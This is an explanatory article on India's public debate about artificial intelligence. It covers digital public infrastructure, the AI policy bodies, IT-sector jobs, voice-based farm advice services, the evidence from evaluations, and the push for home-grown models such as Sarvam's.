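# India's debate on artificial intelligence: development, jobs and risk

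## The institutions, industries and summits behind the debate

Indians have debated artificial intelligence (AI) publicly since at least 2018, when the government published its first national AI strategy, and the debate has widened since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Many of the issues are the same as elsewhere, such as jobs, deepfakes, privacy and whether to pass a law, but India's position is unusual. Its government has spent some fifteen years building digital systems that reach more than a billion people, and officials expect AI to follow the same path. Its best-known export industry sells software and office work of the sort that AI now does well. The most capable AI models come from American companies and, some way behind, Chinese ones, so India is mainly a buyer and user of the technology.

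### Aadhaar, UPI and the official recipe

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which public bodies and private firms build services. The two that matter most for the AI debate are Aadhaar, which issues identity numbers, and UPI, a payment network.

Aadhaar gives each resident who enrols a twelve-digit number tied to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, so a bank, phone company or welfare office can confirm their identity within moments. When the programme began in 2009, officials initially wanted it to weed out fake and duplicate welfare claimants. Welfare schemes were losing 35 to 40 per cent of their money to leakage, according to an estimate in *DPI@2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a roadmap from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The electronic checks later made it cheap to open a bank account, so banks could take on customers who had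 been too poor to interest them. The basic accounts that the government introduced in 2014 numbered 577 million by March 2026, according to *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), an explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The Bureau also counts more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers and about 27 billion identity checks in the financial year 2024–25.

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which began in 2016, lets people move money instantly between bank accounts by phone, whichever banks and apps they use. A street vendor needs little more than a printed QR code to take payments. The National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company with banks on its board, runs the system under the central bank's supervision, and banks and payment apps compete for customers on top of it. In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion transactions, 21 per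 cent more than a year earlier, worth 31.13 lakh crore rupees (a crore is ten million and a lakh crore is a trillion), according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026), a news agency report. UPI accounted for nearly nine in ten of all payment transactions by number, though not by value, in the first half of the year, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes in H1* (2026).

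Drawing on India's experience with digital public infrastructure (DPI), NITI Aayog's DPI roadmap recommends starting with a problem rather than a technology, keeping the shared part small, giving an institution a clear mandate to run it, and letting private firms build the rest. Its main example is bank accounts, which reached 80 per cent coverage in India in eight years. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that this would otherwise have taken 47 years. NITI Aayog proposes the same approach for AI, so that any entrepreneur can use it and every citizen gains from it.

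Prime Minister Narendra Modi made the same argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Biometric Update's *Will India's success with population-scale digital infrastructure translate to AI* reports that he called the success of Aadhaar and UPI "not accidental" and said it rested on "replicable principles". Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder and chairman of the software firm Infosys, who led Aadhaar in its early years, had said more bluntly in 2025 that DPI "will be the basis for using AI", according to Rediff's *India's DPI & AI*.

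NITI Aayog's roadmap warrants some caution because, to a fair extent, the people who built the systems are drawing lessons from their own work. Nilekani sits on its expert council, and its lead contributors come from the consultancy Deloitte and from EkStep, a foundation whose chief executive is also on the council. Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine of political economy, published a much less admiring history, in which the state and the software industry together opened public systems to private business, and people had to enrol in Aadhaar to get social services.

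Even so, the usage figures are hard to dispute. It is unclear whether the same approach would work for AI. The sender of a UPI payment soon knows whether it arrived, but a chatbot can give a farmer bad advice without anyone noticing. Indian institutions also control the systems behind Aadhaar and UPI, but not the leading AI models.

### Who makes AI policy

India has no single AI regulator. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads, and advisers and sector regulators also have roles. The roles in the table come from the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) and Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India.

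| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| MeitY | Lead ministry for AI policy and for technology regulation generally |
| NITI Aayog | Think tank behind the national strategy; advises and coordinates across sectors, but does not regulate |
| Reserve Bank of India (RBI) | Central bank; sets technology and risk rules for banks, lenders and payment firms |
| Securities, insurance and telecom regulators (SEBI, IRDAI, TRAI) | Oversee AI within their own industries |
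| Principal Scientific Adviser | Advises the prime minister and cabinet; consults ministries on AI regulation |
| Prime Minister's Office and National Security Council Secretariat | Hold authority across ministries, and so a great deal of influence |

India's central bank has influenced AI policy well beyond banking. In November 2025, MeitY published its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines, which cover the whole economy. The committee that drafted them developed their seven principles from a report by a Reserve Bank of India committee, according to *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing by the law firm JSA. That report set out a framework for the responsible and ethical enablement of AI, or FREE-AI, in the financial sector.

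Officials also disagree among themselves. MeitY prefers light-touch regulation, but one official who helped to frame AI policy told Mohanty and Sahu that the ministry was "not doing enough" about AI's risks, and a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council published a report in favour of "proactive regulatory intervention". Outsiders may find Indian AI policy hard to interpret because several offices are involved. The guidelines recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate the ministries, a committee of experts to advise it, and adequate resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, whose job is to do research, draft standards and give regulators technical guidance.

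### From the 2018 strategy to the IndiaAI Mission

The finance minister asked for a national AI programme in the 2018 budget speech, and NITI Aayog responded with a strategy under the slogan #AIforAll. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* picked five fields: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It justified the choice by arguing that private firms will not invest enough in areas such as tools for small farmers, because much of the benefit goes to other people, so the state has to lead. It called for policy to aim at "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth".

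The planners acknowledged that India was far behind the leading countries. They proposed to exploit a late mover's advantage by adapting other countries' inventions to Indian needs while building up research at home for the longer term. Whatever worked in India could then spread to other developing countries, for which India would serve as a "garage". The obstacles they listed were scarce expertise, poor access to usable data, high costs, weak privacy rules and too little collaboration. They also expected automation to make some workers redundant. Their main answer was retraining, along with new kinds of work such as data annotation, the labelling of examples from which AI systems learn.

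NITI Aayog called the document a discussion paper and deliberately left out implementation and costs. Six years later, in March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (roughly $1.3 billion) over five years. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, divides the work into seven parts. The government would help provide computing power, home-grown AI models and a platform for datasets. It would also fund start-ups, university courses and local laboratories, and applications that address problems put forward by ministries and state departments. The seventh part, "Safe & Trusted AI", covers technical tools, guidelines and self-assessment checklists for developers. The first computing target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run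 AI models; the Press Information Bureau has since put the number at 38,000.

In 2018 the planners were content to borrow the technology for a while, but by 2024 the cabinet wanted indigenous models and talked of India's "tech sovereignty". It also kept the older aim of social benefit. These aims sometimes conflict, because the cheapest way to get a useful assistant to a farmer next year may well be a foreign model.

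### The IT services industry

IT services firms write, test and run software and business processes for clients, most of them abroad. Around six million Indians work in information technology, about 1 per cent of the workforce, according to The Economist's *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). The trade body Nasscom gives a similar figure, 5.95 million, in Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, but its count covers the whole technology sector, including hardware and product companies, so the number in IT services alone is smaller. The sector is much larger by revenue and exports than by employment. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimated its revenue at $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026, including $149 billion from IT services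 in the narrow sense, and put exports at $246 billion. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026) puts the sector's revenue at nearly 7 per cent of GDP and the United States' share of its exports at almost 60 per cent. To many families, an engineering degree and a job at a firm like Infosys have meant a secure place in the middle class, and far more people plan for that life than get it. The Economist observes that software development and routine work such as payroll are among the tasks AI is best placed to take over, and this worries many people beyond the six million who work in the industry.

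### The summits and the vocabulary of risk

A series of international summits has given the debate many of its terms, as recounted in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, out of concern that people would misuse AI, for example to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where there was more talk of economic opportunity. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries for which India says it speaks.

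The worries raised at Bletchley are now called frontier risk. This is the severe harm that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, might do or make possible, including large cyberattacks, help with weapons and loss of human control. Extinction warnings go further. They are public statements, mostly from Western scientists and executives since 2023, that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. Someone can take frontier risk seriously and still dismiss the extinction warnings. For example, a bank's head of security who fears AI-driven attacks on payment systems need not have any view on human survival.

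### Who holds which position

Most contributions to the Indian debate draw on one or more of five positions. Ministers and the builders of digital public infrastructure (DPI) usually present AI as a means of inclusion. Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, the government's language technology programme, believes that a service people can speak to will overcome language and literacy barriers (Biometric Update, *India's DPI export strategy evolves beyond identity and payments to AI*).

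Others see AI as a test of national self-reliance. They use the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to build, run and control AI systems without depending on foreign firms, though speakers differ on how much of this they mean. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, has raised the issue of control and "kill switches", and says Indians have the talent to build technology as good as anyone's.

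Fear for IT services jobs is strongest among the industry's workers, graduates who hope to join them, and investors. In February 2026, investors sold off Indian IT shares, cutting their value by about $44 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle. Nasscom, speaking for employers, responds that the industry is still adding staff.

Activists, and many lawyers and academics, focus on present harms to rights, such as exclusion from services, surveillance and biased decisions. One activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's use of AI "requires immediate intervention". The idea that AI may endanger humanity reached India largely through extinction warnings from abroad, but Indian policy writers know of it. In 2018 NITI Aayog gave superintelligence a single sentence, describing it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "if it ever does". In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu listed it among thirteen risks,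 along with deepfakes and job losses.

One person can hold several of these positions. In his foreword to the DPI roadmap, Krishnan praises shared systems as a route to inclusion, and he also wants home-grown technology. Nilekani expects AI to reach a billion Indians, but he also chairs a company whose business AI threatens.

The people on record are also not a fair sample of the country. Most of the accessible material is in English, which only a minority of Indians read easily, and it comes overwhelmingly from officials, executives, lawyers and researchers. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen such people. NITI Aayog's roadmap on technology services calls for large-scale retraining, but its expert council includes no one from a trade union. The council consists of company executives, a McKinsey partner, a Nasscom officer and two NITI Aayog staff members.

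## The case for AI as a tool of inclusion

Supporters start from a shortage of trained people. India has about one agricultural extension worker, a public employee who advises farmers, for every 5,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. National guidelines call for one for every 400 in hilly areas and one for every 750 to 1,100 elsewhere. The gap may be smaller, because the Bank also counts about 120,000 extension workers. That would be roughly one for every 1,200 farmers if India has about 140 million farmers, the figure in NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*. Developing countries are also short of doctors, teachers and capable officials, and training enough of them can take generations.

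Existing services are often hard to use. In *Unlocking India's Potential with AI*, Nilekani and Bhojwani (2023) point out that people who cannot read have to rely on someone else to fill in a welfare form, or even to find out whether they qualify. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026) lists three barriers that officials want Bhashini to remove: software that does not understand local languages or accents, complicated screens, and the need to read and type. People who could ask a question aloud on a cheap phone and hear the answer in their own language would avoid all three.

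Supporters also expect this to be cheap. Once the government has paid for software that recognises spoken Odia, every department can use it, so each new user should add little to the cost. According to the World Bank, the cost of farm advice has already fallen from $30–35 per farmer per year for visits in person to about $3.50 for group video screenings and as little as 15 cents for advice by phone.

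If all this is right, waiting carries risks too. A farmer who loses a crop this year for want of advice is harmed by the delay, even though nobody will record the loss as an AI harm. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, calls this "Opportunity Cost as Risk" and argues that a public AI project should be held accountable for the good it fails to do as well as for the damage it causes. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) asks why technology should not first reach the people who need it most. The principle does not always favour speed, though. *ASTRA* gives the example of a farming tool that helps large landowners but misses smallholders with poor connections, which would also count as a failure.

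Among international bodies, the World Bank has come closest to endorsing the Indian view. It argues in a report that AI can supply expertise that poor countries lack, and that these countries should adopt existing tools, adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only later, if ever, try to build leading models. In the report's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that these countries need neither large models nor big data centres, but that "they must hurry".

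### How a public voice service works

Bhashini, which began in July 2022, is mostly a set of language tools that other services use. By February 2026 it handled speech in 22 languages and text in 36, according to the Press Information Bureau. One such service is Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for PM-KISAN, the central government's income support scheme for farmers. The agriculture ministry launched the chatbot in September 2023, and farmers can ask by voice or text whether they are eligible or why an instalment has not arrived, according to Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra*.

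The details vary, but a service of this kind typically goes through five steps when a farmer asks a question in, say, Odia:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into written Odia.
2. Translation software turns the Odia into a language that the rest of the system handles well, usually English or Hindi.
3. The system works out what the farmer wants and looks up the official information. For a late instalment this is the farmer's own record, and for a sick plant it might be a page from an approved crop manual.
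4. The system writes an answer. Older chatbots fill in a template. Newer ones give the retrieved text to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and instruct it to answer from that text and not from memory.
5. Translation software turns the answer back into Odia, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

Looking up an official source this way makes the model less likely to invent something, but the system can still fetch the wrong page, or the model can misread the right one. Errors also add up across the steps. If, for illustration, each of the five steps were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all five would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. Mistakes in the first step are especially awkward because every later step can work correctly and the system will still answer a question the farmer did not ask.

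Accuracy depends on how much speech and text exists in each language. More data will help, but *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that it also matters who produces the language, who digitises it and who helps make the datasets.

The Kisan e-Mitra chatbot received 2.69 million queries in the first 186 days after an upgrade in February 2024, according to *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support* by Wadhwani AI, which developed the chatbot's AI features. In April 2025 a minister told parliament that the chatbot had resolved more than 9.2 million queries, according to Agri Times' *Govt deploys AI-powered Kisan e-Mitra and IoT systems to boost crop productivity* (2025).

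By December 2025 the chatbot's total had reached 9.3 million queries, with more than 8,000 new ones a day, according to a government statement in New Kerala's *India's AI Agri-Revolution*. At that rate the total should have grown by nearly two million since April, but the reported increase is only about 100,000, so at least one of the figures is probably out of date or counts something different.

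The number of queries is also much larger than the number of people served. Between its upgrade and July 2025, the chatbot resolved over 3 million grievances for more than 290,000 farmers, according to Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*. That is about ten grievances per farmer, and it means the chatbot served roughly one in 500 of India's farmers. Some may have returned because they found the service useful, and others because the first answer did not help.

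Bhashini's headline figure of over 4 billion "inferences" also needs careful interpretation, because an inference is one run of a model and a single spoken exchange can take four: one to recognise the speech, two to translate and one to speak.

The government is now extending the approach from payment queries to advice on farming. In February 2026 it launched Bharat-VISTAAR, which gives crop advice and information on ten central schemes by phone, app and website. Its budget was 150 crore rupees, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* (2026). Farmers without smartphones can call a short number, but at launch the service worked only in Hindi and English, so it did little for a farmer who speaks only Tamil or Telugu. In August, NITI Aayog agreed to work with Bhashini on voice-first public services, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Digital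 India BHASHINI Division and NITI Aayog sign SoI to advance multilingual* (2026).

### Nilekani's case for using AI over building the largest models

Nandan Nilekani has long argued that India should lead the world in using AI and leave the largest models to others. "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM," he told an audience in Bengaluru (Inc42, *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*). He was blunter at a Meta event on 23 October 2024, according to Mathew's headline, *'Let the big boys in the Valley do it'*. He has also predicted that India will become the world's AI "use-case capital", mainly in farming, education and health care (BQ Prime, *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*).

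He gave the economic reasoning at a policy forum in New Delhi on 6 August 2026, which IANS covered in *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026). He said Western companies are concentrating on bigger models, more chips and more data centres, but "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised". That means many suppliers end up selling much the same thing cheaply, and the profit moves to whoever uses it well.

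On this account, India's advantage is its experience of getting new systems into everyday use. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, in a conversation with Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, Nilekani called diffusion "a different ball game" from model-building. He said it takes policy, negotiation with incumbents and a great deal of trust-building (Dataquest's *Nilekani and Amodei on building India as the use case capital*). He also announced a coalition, including Anthropic, Google and the Gates Foundation, to create 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. To show that experience carries over, he cited a farm data system that took nine months to set up in Maharashtra and three weeks in Ethiopia (Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*). That is an impressive gain in installation speed, but it doesn't show whether farmers get good advice from the system.

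In April 2025 Nilekani admitted that making AI useful at scale was "turning out to be far more difficult than we thought", and that it was hardest in the public sector (WebJosh's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought*). At the summit he warned of a backlash from white-collar workers if the benefits of AI did not reach people, according to Business Today's *'White-collar worker resentment could wreck AI'* (2026).

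Nilekani is right that using AI has become much cheaper, and developers can download and adapt many capable models for free. But the World Bank also finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and that AI firms are selling below cost to win customers. Prices could stop falling before the models become a commodity. Nilekani also has a stake in the outcome, because Infosys makes its money from applying technology for clients, and several of the coalition's members sell models. None of this makes him wrong, but the people who want India to build its own models have a serious worry about dependence, which cheap access does not resolve. The government is funding both approaches.

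### What evaluations have found

Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI*, a Harvard commentary on the summit, gives three possible meanings of "diffusion": the number of users, the number of local entrepreneurs building on AI tools, or the share of the economy that AI reaches. All three could rise without making any farmer better off. It is more useful to compare outcomes for people who had a service with outcomes for similar people who did not, but such comparisons exist for few Indian services.

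The best evidence comes from Ama Krushi, a phone advice service for farmers in the state of Odisha. The World Bank reports that, in a randomised trial published in 2025, the service improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost at scale. It now reaches more than 7 million farmers. But Ama Krushi started in 2018 as an ordinary phone service and only later added AI, so the trial is mainly evidence for cheap, well-timed advice by phone. Precision Development, which published the trial, also helped to build the service, although random assignment protects against the most obvious sort of bias.

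The strongest Indian result in health care comes from a government assessment in Maharashtra, which compared X-ray software from the Indian company Qure.ai with radiologists screening for tuberculosis and found the software more accurate and cheaper. In Nigeria, however, health workers used the same kind of software with portable X-ray machines at temporary lung clinics. They found only eight more cases than a check of symptoms had, and costs rose significantly. A tool's value depends heavily on what it replaces and what equipment is already there.

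Weather forecasting also looks promising. In 2025 the government texted local AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, and between 31 and 52 per cent of those surveyed had changed their sowing or land preparation, according to the statement in New Kerala. The survey suggests that farmers used the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the changes helped them, since a farmer can also act on a bad forecast. The World Bank does report financial gains from AI forecasts in the state of Telangana, where some farmers saved as much as $560.

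The case is weakest for the talking assistants that the inclusion argument relies on most. The World Bank considers language models in frontline health care "not yet a priority". In a trial in Kenya, a model that checked health workers' decisions improved their record-keeping and use of guidelines, but did not significantly improve patients' health. In a Nigerian study, health workers found a model's feedback helpful but were poor at telling its good advice from bad, so user ratings may be an unreliable way to judge a public chatbot.

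Tutoring software has done better, with average gains equal to about half a year of schooling. However, the six studies behind that figure were done in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States, not India, and the Bank warns that so few small trials may exaggerate the effect.

The World Bank's report is more careful than its press release. It calls AI a historic opportunity but concedes that definitive evidence of better public services at scale is hard to find. The Bank's researchers identified nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 17 measured how a frontline tool affected patients, care or costs in a poor setting. The Bank is more confident about prediction tools that a small team of officials can run centrally, such as weather models, than about assistants that millions of people use directly.

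### Where the comparison with UPI breaks down

Nilekani has held up UPI as a model for spreading AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact*. The comparison works well for shared infrastructure such as Bhashini, which saves each department from building its own speech recogniser, much as UPI saves each payment app from making a separate deal with every bank.

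It works much less well for the answers, because a wrong answer may go unnoticed, whereas a failed payment is soon discovered. Suppose a voice service recommends twice the right dose of pesticide. The advice sounds sensible, the damage appears weeks later, and the farmer may well blame the weather. Language models make this worse because, as Aggarwal and colleagues explain, their training favours fluent text over true text, so their mistakes tend to be persuasive. Aggarwal and colleagues also say that India has too few documented cases of AI harm to classify the risks properly. A lack of complaints about a farm chatbot is therefore very weak evidence that its advice is right.

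Advice, unlike money, also varies in usefulness from place to place. The World Bank warns that guidance suited to Kenya's Great Rift Valley could do harm on the plains of Bihar.

The costs also differ. The Bank finds that for services the public uses directly, most of the cost comes from serving each user rather than from setup, and that assistants built on large language models are particularly expensive to run at scale. It estimates that generative AI advice costs under a dollar per conversation, whereas Ama Krushi's phone service can cost 15 cents per farmer for a whole year. The Bank also cites an estimate that costs could fall another tenfold, but the source is an OpenAI web page about one of the company's own customers. Nilekani's target is one rupee, or about one US cent, per inference. If the industry reaches it, the case for AI on cost will be much stronger.

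It is also unclear who is liable when AI fails in welfare or health care. The summit's declaration does not settle the question, as the economist Ravindran AM notes in Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* (2026). The poorest users, some of whom have already lost benefits through faulty digital checks, are the least able to afford a court case to resolve it.

Developers can reduce the danger by tying answers to approved documents, trying to provoke harmful advice before launch, and sending risky questions to a human expert. The last is probably the most reliable, but it needs agronomists and doctors, who are in short supply. It makes sense to begin with questions that have a definite answer on file, such as whether the government has paid an instalment, because the farmer can check the reply against a bank balance. Users can't check crop and medical advice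 this way, so it needs trials that measure harvests and health before the government offers it to everyone.

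## The case for Indian models and Indian computing power

### From Altman's remark to DeepSeek

On 7 June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took questions at an Economic Times event in New Delhi. Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who used to run Google India, asked where an Indian team could build something substantial in AI. He had in mind three very bright engineers with $10 million rather than $100 million, according to Analytics Drift. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and that such a team shouldn't try. According to DailyAI, he then said "it's your job to like trying anyway" and that he believed both things.

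Reports often left out the second half of Altman's answer. SightsIn Plus, for example, ran a differently worded version that ended with the advice not to attempt it. Altman was also talking about a small start-up, not a country. At the same event he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*).

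Indian executives still took it as a challenge. C.P. Gurnani, then head of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra, tweeted "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED", and Anandan replied that nobody should underestimate 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship. Sanjeev Bikhchandani, co-founder of the internet company Info Edge, pointed to the size of the local market, according to Rajguru in *Dear Sam Altman, it’s your country’s digital governance that’s hopeless!* A few people were less offended, including the novelist Chetan Bhagat (2023), whose *Sam Altman isn’t totally wrong* gave five reasons why India lags in innovation.

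The argument changed in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built for far less than its rivals were spending. Ten days later MeitY called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and several Indian AI leaders said DeepSeek had inspired them, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Back in Delhi on 5 February, Altman told the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that people had perhaps taken his remark out of context, but that he still thought staying at the frontier was expensive (Storyboard18).

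DeepSeek weakened the idea that only American companies could afford to compete. Its example is much weaker evidence that Anandan's three engineers could do so, because DeepSeek was a well-funded lab with its own large computing cluster.

### What people want from sovereign AI

People who call for sovereign AI usually want some mix of AI that works well in Indian languages, independence from foreign suppliers, and prestige. Speeches tend to present these as a single goal, although they can require quite different spending.

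The language aim is the most practical. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, says that about 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. He says AI for India has to be native to Indian languages and work by voice. A foreign model could meet this aim if it were good enough, and Raghavan concedes that foreign models have improved.

He argued for AI independence at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, in a speech covered in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Colonial India exported cotton and imported cloth, he said, and now "we are exporting data and importing intelligence". He argued that foreign companies use Indians' questions to improve their models, which then attract still more Indian users. Another worry is that the United States and China could use access to AI as leverage. India has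 already had to request access to Mythos, a restricted model from Anthropic.

These two worries have different remedies. A company that runs a downloaded model on servers in India doesn't send its questions abroad, no matter who trained the model. The developer also can't take back a model that others have already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. A country that has never trained a large model would then struggle to make a replacement. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder, seems to have this in mind when he says that India needs "our own ability to build models" for its various applications (ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026)).

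Appeals to prestige are common in official writing. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) ties India's emergence as a "global digital power" to its ability to build its own AI. Vaishnaw said in 2025 that a 70-billion-parameter model Sarvam was then planning could compete with some of the best in the world (IndianStartupNews). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Prestige may have practical benefits, such as persuading good engineers to stay, but seeking it encourages developers to build large models even where a small one would serve a farmer or clerk just as well.

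Independence is also a matter of degree. Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026) quotes a description of sovereignty as layers, from chips through efficient data centres and models to finished applications. India is working on the models but "will have to import" chips, perhaps for another five years. An Indian model trained on American chips is therefore independent only in the model layer.

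### How tokenisers make Indian languages more expensive

The way text is divided for language models is one reason to design them with Indian languages in mind. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, which the model processes and generates one at a time. The tokeniser's vocabulary is fixed before the model is trained and consists mostly of sequences that were common in a sample of text. If the sample is largely English, "farmer" will probably be a single token, while an Odia word may be split into many.

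Indian scripts make this worse because the standard computer encoding uses three bytes for each character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, compared with one for an English letter. The Hindi word for farmer, *kisan*, has five characters in Devanagari and takes up fifteen bytes, while the English word takes up six. Many tokenisers split unfamiliar text into single bytes, so in the worst case *kisan* would become fifteen tokens.

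Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?*, a business essay, suggests that a sentence of 10 tokens in English may need 30 or 40 in an Indian language. Here is what that could mean for a public advice service, with numbers chosen purely for illustration:

| | English | Odia, English-first tokeniser | Odia, better tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sentence | 10 | 30 | 15 |
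| Tokens in a 20-sentence answer | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Cost of a million answers, at 100 rupees per million tokens | 20,000 rupees | 60,000 rupees | 30,000 rupees |
| Sentences that fit in a limit of 120,000 tokens | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The last row matters because a model can take in only so many tokens at once, a limit called its context window. A crop manual of 6,000 sentences would fit in English, but in Odia the service would have to leave out a third of it. Answers in Odia would also take about three times as long to write.

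Engineers measure the problem by "fertility", the average number of tokens per word. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company's tokeniser has lower fertility on Indian text than other open tokenisers, and that the difference is largest in less-resourced languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. On Nvidia's H100 chips, Sarvam's smaller model produces three to six times as much text per chip as a comparable version of Qwen3, a Chinese model. Sarvam reports gains of up to tenfold in Indian languages when the tokeniser's efficiency is included.

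This is a good argument for better tokenisers, but a weaker one for training a national model from scratch. A foreign company can include more Indian text when it builds its next tokeniser. Indian developers can add tokens to an open foreign model and train it further, which costs much less than training a new one. In the example above, the better tokeniser saves only 30,000 rupees per million answers, so a service would have to produce a huge number of answers before the savings alone paid for a new model.

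Training from scratch gives a developer control over what goes into the model. Sarvam says it devoted a substantial part of its multilingual training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and its safety training covered risks specific to India. Foreign developers could do the same but have less reason to.

### What Indian developers have built

Much of the groundwork came from AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that makes open datasets and translation and speech models for Indian languages. Raghavan and Kumar worked there before they founded Sarvam in 2023. Krutrim, a company started by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing firm Ola, also builds Indian-language models. BharatGen, a publicly funded project based at IIT Bombay, is the largest beneficiary of the IndiaAI Mission's model programme, with 900 to 988.6 crore rupees, according to IMPRI's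 *From Proposals to Products*.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim | Krutrim-2 | 12 billion | February 2025 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam-M, based on the French model Mistral Small | 23.6 billion | 2025 |
| BharatGen | Param2 | 17 billion | February 2026 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | February 2026 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | February 2026 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B-1711, an update | about 105 billion | November 2026 |

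The two Sarvam models of February 2026 are the most important of these, because Sarvam trained them from scratch in India and released them for anyone to download. *3 Takeaways From the IndiaAI Summit*, an investor's newsletter by activatesignal, reports that Sarvam did this with about 4,000 GPUs and a core engineering team of around 15 people. Both models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. The larger one uses about 10 billion of its 106 billion parameters at a time, so it is fairly cheap to run.

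In Sarvam's results, its 105B model beats GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost the same size, on every listed test except one in software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found the reverse overall. Its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026) gave the 105B model 18 on a combined index, against 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers choose which tests to show, so an index common to all the models is probably the better guide to general ability. Sarvam and Artificial Analysis both found the 105B model relatively strong at some multi-step tasks with tools.

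On a test of factual knowledge, both Sarvam models tried to answer far more questions than comparable models did, instead of declining to answer, and they often made things up. This is a problem for public services such as farm advice, though having the models look up approved documents would reduce the harm.

Sarvam's claim is strongest in Indian languages, which neither of those comparisons measures. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, once in the native script and once in the Latin letters that people often use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models, and Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average. Testing both scripts is sensible because people write in both. But prompts that start out in English will miss many questions a villager in Odisha would ask, and Gemini may not be a reliable judge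 of good Santali.

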